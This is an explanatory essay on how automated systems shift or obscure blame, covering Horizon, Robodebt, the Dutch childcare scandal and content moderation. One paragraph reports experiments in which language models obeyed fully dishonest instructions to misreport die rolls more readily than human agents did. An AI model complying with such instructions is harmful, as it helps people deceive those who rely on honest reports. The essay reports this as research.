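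Elish sees the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped warning of a stall. Lowering the nose was the right response, but each time a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

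In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

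None of these operators was blameless. The Air France pilots had enough time to recover from the stall, and the police believed the Uber driver had been streaming a television programme. But a person who deserves some blame can still receive too much. Elish doesn't offer a way to calculate the fair share, and she chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often operators are blamed too much.

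She does include a case in which operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could tell it had malfunctioned only when patients complained of pain, and investigators had months to find the cause before the story reached the newspapers. This suggests that operators are most at risk of blame when the public demands a quick explanation and the operators had a control they could, in theory, have used. The clerk who confirmed the cleaner's refusal would be easy to blame for not pressing the "override" button, even though the button did little for the cleaner when the clerk had no payroll record.

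### Delegating a decision and laundering it

An agency may also benefit when people look in the wrong place. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this to money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with honest income to hide where it came from. In their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when all five of these conditions hold:

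1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It gives another person, process or system a part in causing what happens there.
3. It presents that process as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so, it obscures its own part in causing the results.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for what happened.

In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject, so she sets up a committee of people she knows will vote to abolish it. When colleagues complain, she replies that the committee decided. Another head might expect the same vote but appoint a committee because she believes departments should govern themselves. This second head isn't laundering anything, because she can honestly explain everything she did.

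The school district in Houston, Texas, for example, began using a company's software in 2012 to score teachers by their pupils' test results. Over three years the district pushed out between 20 and 25 per cent of those rated ineffective. The company kept its method secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes, saying this would mean paying for a new analysis of every teacher and might change everyone else's score. Teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal court sided with them on their right to a fair procedure. The district had defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but Rubel and colleagues argue that pupils' progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it, so the district had not explained why it was dismissing these particular teachers.

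They also describe a Wisconsin sentencing case in which they think a court avoided laundering. The judge had seen a program's prediction that the defendant, Eric Loomis, was at high risk of reoffending, but gave separate reasons for a long sentence. The state's supreme court then required judges to support such predictions with independent factors. Rubel and colleagues admit that the judge may unknowingly have found reasons to fit the program's prediction. This is a serious possibility because experts often move towards advice they have seen. A defendant can still challenge written reasons, even if they aren't what persuaded the judge.

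Rubel and colleagues think that a company can launder its agency through negligence alone, without planning to deceive anyone. This makes the idea easier to apply, because nobody has to prove a motive, but "laundering" sounds deliberate, so the word is harsher than some cases deserve. The definition also depends heavily on what counts as an adequate account. The agency is laundering if it tells the cleaner that "a neutral system assessed your claim", but not if it tells her that it accepted wrong refusals for 3 in 100 eligible people to limit wrong payments. The second answer leaves her no better off financially, but she can at least argue with it.

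Rubel and colleagues also apply their definition to Matthias's responsibility gap. Suppose a company sells a learning robot as a safe toy without testing whether it might knock over a toddler. If a child is hurt and the company says nobody could have predicted what the robot would learn, it is using the responsibility gap as an excuse. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether genuine gaps exist. But anyone who claims that one exists should first have to show what they tested and what they knew.

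### Can someone take the blame while nobody answers?

Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, describes what seems to be the opposite of the arrangement Elish describes. In the Salon interview *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he defines an accountability sink as a mechanism that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner. The Dutch agency that collected traffic fines had something close to one. According to Bovens and Zouridis, it initially left its telephone number off penalty notices because it didn't want the public to contact it.

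Davies set out to write about bad managers but came to think that some accountability sinks are necessary. A modern economy is too complicated for individuals to make every decision, and most people want a judge to follow written law instead of her own preferences. Davies adds in his blog post *the plurality of accountability (sinks)* that managers build some sinks to protect themselves, while others appear because an organisation makes decisions in huge numbers. He told Salon that he worries most about a broken "feedback link", when the people a decision affects can't reach those who could change it. A written policy with a working appeals process is therefore much less dangerous than one without.

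The same case can involve both the excessive blame that Elish describes and the lack of accountability that Davies describes, because the person blamed may have no power to change the decision. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies gives the example of an airline passenger who loses out because of a company policy. The passenger gets angry with the gate attendant, who can't change the policy, and the managers who wrote it hear nothing. Britain's Horizon scandal was far more serious, because sub-postmasters went to prison over shortfalls that faulty accounting software had created.

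The two problems may reinforce each other. If the agency disciplines the clerk, the public may believe that someone has answered for the decision to refuse the cleaner and stop asking about the software. But the problems don't always occur together. When a website refuses an application automatically, there may be no employee to blame. And an airline can treat a pilot too harshly and still repair the fault that misled him.

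Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This is false as a description of what happens, since Elish's operators suffered for things they barely controlled. It works better as a standard of fairness, but it should also count the power people had when they made the decision. Even if the developer has left the company and can no longer change the software, he should still have to explain the threshold he chose.

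An investigator could tell these accounts apart by looking at the agency's records.

| Account | What the records would show | What would help the next claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands (Nissenbaum) | Each contract covers one step, and nobody tested the whole process | One body answers for the entire decision |
| Discretion moved to designers (Bovens and Zouridis) | A designer decided that the latest month's pay showed "regular" income | The agency publishes the rule so that a court or parliament can reject it |
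| Responsibility gap (Matthias) | Even careful testing would not have revealed the problem with late wages | A fund compensates people without finding fault |
| Moral crumple zone (Elish) | The agency disciplined a clerk who couldn't see the payroll record | Investigators establish who had control before anyone punishes the clerk |
| Agency laundering (Rubel and colleagues) | Managers presented the system as neutral and never disclosed their own choices | Managers must state which errors they accepted and why |
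| Accountability sink (Davies) | Appeals produce the same score again, and no one passes on complaints | An appeals officer can pay the claimant and have the rule changed |

Most of these findings are compatible, except for the responsibility gap, which shrinks with every document showing that someone knew about the problem. Davies makes a similar point about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One can blame the engineers who discounted warnings about its rubber seals, poor communication between their company and NASA, a weaker safety policy at NASA, or political pressure to launch often. All four explanations can be true, and people tend to choose the one that leads to whomever they want to blame.

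### Experiments on dishonesty and blame

These accounts rest mostly on argument and selected cases. Experiments can test the narrower claim that using a machine makes it easier to do wrong or to escape punishment for it.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies of people who could gain by cheating, with more than 8,000 participants in total. In the main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some made the reports themselves, while others had a machine do it. Of those who delegated, some wrote rules for what the machine should report, some chose the data it would learn from, and some only set a dial between accuracy and profit.

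About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to write rules and 12 to 16 per cent when they set the dial. To cheat with a rule, a person has to state the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one, but they can turn a dial towards profit without putting the lie into words.

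The rule-writers also used a machine but cheated much less than the others, which suggests that vague instructions weaken people's scruples more than the mere presence of a machine does. Vague instructions may have a similar effect when an agency asks a supplier to "reduce wrong payments" without saying how many eligible people it is willing to refuse. The die-roll studies support this only by analogy, since their participants were cheating for small sums and the agency may have an honest purpose.

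In further studies, Köbis and colleagues had people give written instructions to human agents or to language models such as GPT-4o. People didn't always ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to. But the models were much more likely than the humans to obey fully dishonest instructions, and explicit prohibitions usually reduced this obedience without eliminating it. Those models are now old, so their exact rates of obedience are weak evidence about current ones. The general risk remains, though. A human subordinate may refuse an improper order, and an organisation that replaces him with software loses that safeguard unless the software refuses too.

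*Hiding behind machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could delegate a task, which might harm someone, to either a person or a machine. They escaped punishment more easily when they had delegated to a machine. Delegating to a person can also spread the blame, so the comparison suggests that using a machine protected them more than delegation alone would have.

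Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect on anger in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*. In eight studies, more than 3,900 participants read about companies whose hiring discriminated against women. They were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable. The main reason was that they didn't think an algorithm could be prejudiced. That view of the software is sensible, but it doesn't excuse the company, which chose the software and could have tested it. The participants only read about the cases, though, and women rejected by such a company might well be angrier.

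In the malpractice experiments, mock jurors were also slightly more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, but they were harsher when the AI had been right and the radiologist wrong. An official who understands this has two reasons to let the machine decide, whether or not its answer is correct.

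## When an institution treats computer output as proof

An official who follows a machine to avoid blame affects one decision at a time, but an institution can do more damage by using the machine's output as proof against anyone who disputes it. A computer produces a figure, and staff record it, for example as a debt on someone's account. The institution then presents the record as evidence of the debt, and the person has to prove it wrong. If they complain, an investigator checks the same system, finds the same figure and rejects the complaint. By then several documents may support the figure, but only because they are all based on it.

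In early 2004, the computer at Lee Castleton's post office in Bridlington, Yorkshire, began to show cash shortfalls. He called the Post Office's helpline 91 times. Fujitsu, the company that ran the software, examined the system's own data and reported no fault. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and the judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show they were wrong. He had no lawyer and no access to Fujitsu's records of known faults. He lost in 2007, and the order to pay £321,000 in legal costs bankrupted him.

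### Horizon's missing money

Castleton's computer ran Horizon, an accounting system that the state-owned Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Most branches belong to self-employed sub-postmasters. At the end of each accounting period, they counted their cash and stock and compared the totals with Horizon's. If a customer deposited £2,000 and a fault made Horizon record the deposit twice, the till would hold £2,000 less than the balance on the screen, although nobody had taken anything.

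The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded that they repay any shortfall they couldn't explain. They also had to accept the figures before they could start trading in the next period. Some used their savings to fill the gap. Others declared cash they didn't have, which let the Post Office accuse them of false accounting even if a software fault had caused the shortfall.

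The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so the same organisation was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. About 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Many of the accused pleaded guilty to false accounting, some because the Post Office offered to drop a charge of theft in return.

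### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. According to the Law Gazette, Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it served "no useful purpose". The repeal was meant to avoid wasting time on proving that every till and telephone exchange worked, since most computer evidence is routine. A defendant with a real reason to doubt a machine could still raise that doubt in court.

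Sub-postmasters had a real reason to doubt the computer's figures but could seldom prove it. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but defendants who did not know about the log could not ask for it. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer had received a document about a fault that made branch balances wrong. Her defence never saw the document, and the lawyer has denied knowing about the fault at the time.

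The presumption can also lead a court to mistake a system's overall accuracy for the probability that a particular shortfall is real. Suppose Horizon creates a false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000, and sub-postmasters steal in another one in 10,000. With 12,000 branches, there are 144,000 accounts a year, so about 14 will show a false shortfall and about 14 a theft. Horizon is right 99.99 per cent of the time, yet half of the people it appears to incriminate are innocent. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for any large system.

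The presumption explains only part of the scandal. It was not a factor when defendants pleaded guilty, or in the civil case that Castleton lost because he had signed his accounts. Section 69 might not have protected the other defendants, since a prosecutor could usually satisfy it with a certificate from someone responsible for the computer, and a Fujitsu employee who believed in Horizon could have signed one. Prosecutors also had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed in that duty. The judges said it had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss and left the accused to prove otherwise. The presumption made this easier, but it did not require the Post Office to withhold evidence.

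### What the Post Office knew

A group of 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, took the Post Office to the High Court. In December 2019 the judge, Sir Peter Fraser, ruled that faults in Horizon could create shortfalls and had done so, and that the original version was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

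Fraser described the Post Office's attitude as "a simple institutional obstinacy or refusal to consider any possible alternatives". The Irish Times column on the blocked Gmail account cites this description alongside automation complacency. Complacency may well describe the early years. A helpline worker in 2001 probably had no idea that Horizon could double a deposit, and an auditor who found less cash than the screen showed would naturally suspect the person who held the keys. But complacency is a weaker explanation for the period when sub-postmasters were telling the Post Office that Horizon was wrong, and the Post Office was telling many of them that nobody else had the problem.

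Later events are harder to attribute to misplaced trust. In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer, whose evidence had supported prosecutions, had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office soon stopped bringing such prosecutions, but it did not disclose the advice to most of the people it had already convicted. It then spent years defending Horizon in court. In a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, one peer said this had cost more than £100 million of public money. By then, the Post Office had a strong interest in not finding out about the faults, because admitting them would have undermined hundreds of convictions.

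Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry. In his first volume, published in July 2025, he wrote that "a number of senior, and not so senior, employees" knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, according to The Post Office Project. An employee who knew and stayed silent was concealing the truth, whereas one who should have known may have trusted the software too much or preferred not to ask. Williams has not yet published his findings on which individuals knew and which only should have known.

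That first volume mainly concerns the harm to victims and their compensation. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, and that at least 59 more had considered it. When it responded to the volume, the Post Office had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to its apology, *We apologise unreservedly*. That averages about £132,000 each.

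In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July that the other five volumes were still "some months away". He has to warn everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies. The police are waiting for his final report before they recommend any charges, according to the website Post Office Scandal.

In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining Post Office convictions, but it did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions. *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Flinders, 2026) reports that the department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. The government announced a review of these cases in February 2025. In a motion of 26 November 2026, *Prosecutions of postmasters review*, MPs complained that the government had still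 not appointed anyone to carry out the review.

### Where reform of the presumption stands

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing it through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Her amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have made computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Prosecutors could have used an undisputed phone record as before, but would have needed to support a disputed Horizon balance with evidence that it was reliable.

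Peers from several parties backed her. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter in which the minister described stricter rules abroad. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before anyone relies on their output. He pointed out that criminal justice in these countries had not stopped functioning.

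The minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment. Arbuthnot accepted this but said it left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". The bill became law in April without her clause. In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer worked. This is a fair objection to bringing back section 69 but a weak one to Chakrabarti's amendment, which would have required proof only when someone had reasonable grounds for a challenge.

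The committee signed new rules in June, and most took effect on 5 October. Its minutes for that meeting do not mention computer evidence. Any further changes will affect how people challenge such evidence but leave the presumption itself in force.

A new rule will help little unless defendants can examine the system. During the March debate, one peer asked how a person accused because of a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system". Chakrabarti's amendment left the details to rules of court. A defendant in Misra's position would have needed the error log, the record of remote changes and an expert who could interpret both.

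Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the government, argues that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date because police and prosecutors now use AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face-matching program can work exactly as designed and still pick out the wrong man. A jury would learn much more from the program's error rate on similar photographs than from proof that it "worked properly".

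The Post Office is defending convictions based on Capture, a program on floppy disks that some branches used before Horizon. The government has agreed to compensate Capture's victims, but the Post Office has opposed the first appeal against a Capture conviction. Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that such convictions were unsafe.

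### Robodebt

Horizon's errors came from faults in the system, but the Australian government created false debts with software that did what officials had asked.

Australians on unemployment benefit had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only employers' reports of what they had paid over a longer period, usually a year. From 2015 the government compared the two sets of figures automatically, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. If the figures seemed inconsistent and the person did not supply better information, the software divided the tax office's total evenly among the fortnights.

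Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, which is A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year and truthfully reports no earnings for them. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, as if she had earned A$1,000 in each. Under the rules for a single person at the time, the first A$104 of fortnightly income did not affect the benefit. Each dollar from there to A$254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each further dollar by 60 cents.

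| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction for earnings from A$104 to A$254 | A$0 | A$75.00 |
| Reduction for earnings above A$254 | A$0 | A$447.60 |
| Overpayment in each fortnight | A$0 | A$522.60 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$6,793.80 |

The department could add a 10 per cent recovery fee, which would bring her debt to A$7,473.18. The arithmetic and the tax office's total are correct, but the assumption that she earned the money evenly over the year is wrong. The department already had her reports of zero earnings, which were consistent with the yearly figure.

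She now has to find payslips from a job she may have left years ago. If she can't, a review that starts from the same yearly total will produce the same debt. Meanwhile, the department could pass her account to a debt collector or take her tax refund. Before the scheme was automated, staff also used averaging, but they asked employers for records and checked only about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 notices a week.

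The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that an averaged income could not establish a debt. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded that money and paid A$112 million to settle the claimants' lawsuit. In September 2025 it agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, after new evidence emerged about what officials had known.

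A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, set out that evidence in July 2023. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law, so the government would need new legislation. An early version of the proposal acknowledged this, but the version that went to cabinet did not. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

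The department had many later opportunities to stop the scheme. In 2017 the barrister Hogan-Doran, writing about "computer says no", used it as an example of how an error in automation can make a decision legally invalid. That year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled repeatedly that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no higher tribunal gave a public ruling on the point. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that the practice was unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme.

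The consequences were much lighter for individuals than for the budget. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. It could punish only those still in the service, and their penalties ranged from reprimands to fines and demotions. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest.

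Automation bias explains little of this, because the scheme saved money largely by removing the staff who used to check. Some of those who remained saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to explain how the scheme was producing false debts. Training her to be more sceptical of computers would have achieved nothing, because her managers had the information and kept the policy. Some ministers and senior officials may have believed that a computer's comparison of two official records must be sound, and the word "data-matching" probably encouraged that belief. It might have excused someone in 2015, but it was a poor excuse after two years of tribunal rulings. Calling the debts a computer error would come close to agency laundering.

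### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt's software calculated the debts itself. In the Netherlands, software helped choose which families officials would investigate, and the officials then demanded the money.

Dutch parents receive a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to an official. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority later ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its handling of nationality data. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the officials did not learn why the model had given an application a high score, so they had to look for a problem without knowing what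 it might be.

Even a trivial problem could be ruinous because of how the tax authority applied the law. Suppose a family's childcare costs €13,500 a year. The benefit covers €12,000 and the parents should pay the other €1,500, but they can prove only €1,200 of their share. Their proven costs are 2.2 per cent below the full amount, so a proportionate correction would cut the benefit by 2.2 per cent and they would owe €267. The authority instead demanded the whole €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019, when it ruled that the law did allow smaller corrections.

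A family with the same €300 gap and a low score would probably have kept everything. The model therefore affected who suffered under the rule, and made people without Dutch nationality more likely to be among them. It may also have reinforced its own errors. If officials examine foreign parents more often, they will find more mistakes among them, and a model that learns from those results can treat nationality as a sign of risk.

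Officials chose some of the victims without the model. In one of the worst cases, in 2014, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, treated its customers as suspects too, and stopped payments to hundreds of families who used it. Officials also judged, often on thin evidence, that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and then refused them an affordable repayment plan.

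In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo advising that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Managers set it aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee concluded that the families had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

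Automation bias may have made the officials' treatment of flagged families worse. An official who knows only that a computer flagged a file as risky may read an unsigned form as a sign of fraud. It is unclear how often this happened. But an official who ignored the score and read the file with an open mind would still have found the missing €300, and her instructions would still have required her to reclaim €12,000.

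## Content moderation

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts break a platform's rules and then removing, hiding or labelling them. The Dutch officials opened a file on each family the software flagged, but social media companies handle so many posts that nobody looks at most of them, and a person who does look may have only seconds. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), three Meta employees, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that machines decide nearly every case within their scope unless the law requires a person to decide. Staff have largely moved from making decisions to checking samples of them, to measure how often the machines are right.

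### From an upload to a flag

When someone uploads a picture, software can compare it with a bank of material that the company has already decided to remove. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* explains that platforms' early automated tools, which targeted child abuse images and copyright infringement, just looked for duplicates. Matching involves no judgement about the new post, so whoever adds the original to the bank is best placed to prevent a mistake. Staff who deal with later copies have little reason to reopen a question that a colleague seems to have settled.

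At some point Meta's bank came to include a political cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man, and the software then removed it whenever anyone posted it. According to The Verge, 215 people appealed and 98 per cent of them won. The staff who handled those appeals evidently did not defer to the software. But restoring a post did not remove the cartoon from the bank, and Meta left it there until the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, took up the case.

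An image bank can also lack images that belong in it. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes two fake nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had added the American image to its bank because of press coverage. The Indian image had no such coverage, and Meta added it only after the board asked why it wasn't there. A private person whose fake image never makes the news would have to find and report every copy.

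If a post matches nothing in the bank, a classifier can score how likely it is to break a rule, based on patterns learned from earlier examples. In one of the board's first cases, a classifier removed an Instagram post from Brazil about the symptoms of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs showed nipples, which Meta generally bans but allows for medical purposes. The words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Anyone who could read them would have seen the mistake, but no person reviewed the post before the software removed it.

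Meta then improved how its systems recognise such context. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of straight to removal. Some of those posts may have broken the rules, so the figure is not a count of the classifier's errors.

### A million posts

Someone at the company has to choose the score at which the software acts. Suppose users upload a million posts, of which 1 per cent break the rules. At the chosen threshold, the classifier catches 90 per cent of the bad posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers look at every flagged post, confirm all the correct flags and overturn half of the false ones.

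| | Posts that break the rules | Innocent posts |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Removed after review | 9,000 | 4,950 |

More than half of the flagged posts are harmless because harmless posts far outnumber harmful ones. The cockpit alarm was usually false for the same reason. Of the posts removed after review, 35 per cent are still harmless.

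Now suppose the company raises the threshold, so that the classifier catches 70 per cent of the bad posts and wrongly flags only 0.2 per cent of the others. It would flag 7,000 bad posts and 1,980 innocent ones. Even without reviewers, the company would remove fewer than half as many innocent posts as before, though it would miss 2,000 more bad ones. Adding a reviewer therefore doesn't necessarily protect users better than changing the threshold.

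The people who choose the threshold could see this, but high overall accuracy may lead them not to look. At the lower threshold, the classifier judges 98.9 per cent of all posts correctly, slightly less than the 99 per cent that a program that flagged nothing would get right.

Average error rates also hide differences between languages. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system that labels videos, mainly to train other moderation software. In the language group where it did worst, its false-positive rate was 13.2 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent more generally. The system accepts a label automatically when the model is very confident either way, and sends uncertain cases to people. This saves a great deal of work, but those reviewers would never see mistakes the model made with high confidence, so the company also has staff check a sample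 of the automatically accepted labels, at the same rate as labels from people.

### On the reviewer's screen

The reviewers in the example could have caught all 9,900 false flags, but several things might stop them. Nearly half of the flags are correct, so agreeing is often right. A long queue leaves little time to look up a slang word or watch a whole video, and correcting a label can take more effort than accepting it. If the screen shows the classifier's verdict before the reviewer has reached their own, the reviewer may also look for reasons to agree.

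There is little detailed evidence about working moderators. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the closest experiment, in which 410 online workers labelled excerpts from community discussions. In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York and chose which themes from a list applied to each. Some worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by a language model, either as text beside the excerpt or already highlighted as answers.

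The workers followed GPT-4's suggestions so often that the overall pattern of labels changed significantly. They also felt more confident and said they understood the task better, but they took an average of between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for workers without suggestions. They may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

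Many of the excerpts had no single correct label, so following the model was not always a mistake. The workers failed simple comprehension checks no more often with suggestions than without, so they were still reading, but the suggestions influenced their conclusions. This is worrying for rules about harassment or hate speech, which also involve judgement. Deference may also grow with practice. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators questioned a language model's labels at first and grew more comfortable with them over time.

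Schroeder and colleagues also found that the model appeared significantly more accurate when they graded it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A moderation company could make the same mistake in its audits. If the auditor sees the classifier's decision and is swayed by it, the audit will undercount the classifier's errors.

*When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a project on labelling hate speech, uses a design that avoids some of this. A person and a language model label every text separately. If they disagree, a human judge chooses between the two labels without knowing which came from the model, and so can't defer to the machine or dismiss it. However, the project has to pay for a person to read every text, which is the expense that platforms use classifiers to avoid.

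### The notice and the appeal

When a platform removes a post by mistake, the person who wrote it is the most likely to notice. She knows whether she was joking, or condemning the slogan she quoted. A notice that names only a broad rule gives her little to argue with, and she may assume that the platform is right or that nobody will read her appeal. The Oversight Board wants notices to explain why a post was removed and whether a person or a machine made the decision. It also wants appeal forms to let people explain context, such as satire. The Board says features Meta has introduced at its urging already help millions of users.

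YouTube's 2020 figures show unusually clearly how many mistakes appeals can find. When the pandemic sent many of its reviewers home in March, YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review, accepting that the software would take down some harmless ones. Between April and June it removed about 11.4 million videos, nearly twice as many as in the previous three months. Uploaders appealed about 320,000 of those removals, and YouTube restored half of the videos, up from about a quarter of those appealed in the previous three months. It generally didn't add penalties to a channel's record for videos that no person had reviewed, which limited the harm of a mistake. Later that year it had human reviewers do more of the work again.

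The 160,000 restored videos were 1.4 per cent of those removed. That doesn't mean the other removals were correct, since most uploaders never appealed. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta point out that successful appeals can still be used to establish a minimum error rate, however unrepresentative the people who appeal may be. The calculation is:

minimum share of removals that were wrong = successful appeals × share of them that deserved to succeed ÷ all removals

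In one hypothetical example, a platform promises that no more than 3 per cent of its removals will be mistakes. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. The platform has broken its promise unless more than 36 per cent of those reversals were themselves mistakes. If it had reversed only 10,000, that would not show that it had kept its promise.

The true error rate can be far above the minimum. In the example of a million posts, the platform removed 13,950, of which 4,950 were innocent, so its true error rate was about 35 per cent. If 5 per cent of the innocent authors appeal and all of them win, the platform will restore about 248 posts, or 1.8 per cent of those it removed. If it published this figure as its error rate, it would understate the true rate by a factor of about 20. It could lower the figure further by rejecting more appeals.

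The person who handles the appeal has more time and information than the first reviewer, but often uses the same rulebook and software. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the classifier, the appeals staff and the auditors may all rely on the same wrong interpretation of a policy, so nobody notices the error. Appeals staff may also defer to the original decision because they would be in much more trouble for restoring the account of a real child abuser than for leaving an innocent person banned.

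That may be relevant to a wave of account bans in 2025, when many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them. Meta accused some of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 100 people contacted the BBC, and Meta restored several accounts after the BBC asked its press office about them. Meta admitted that a technical error had affected some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the bans were mistaken. For some users, a journalist's email worked when the appeal process had not, as it did for the columnist locked out of Gmail.

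### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users several ways to challenge a platform. When a platform restricts a post or an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons disclosing any use of automation. All but the smallest online platforms also send these statements to a public database. Users can complain to the platform free of charge. Under Article 20, the platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

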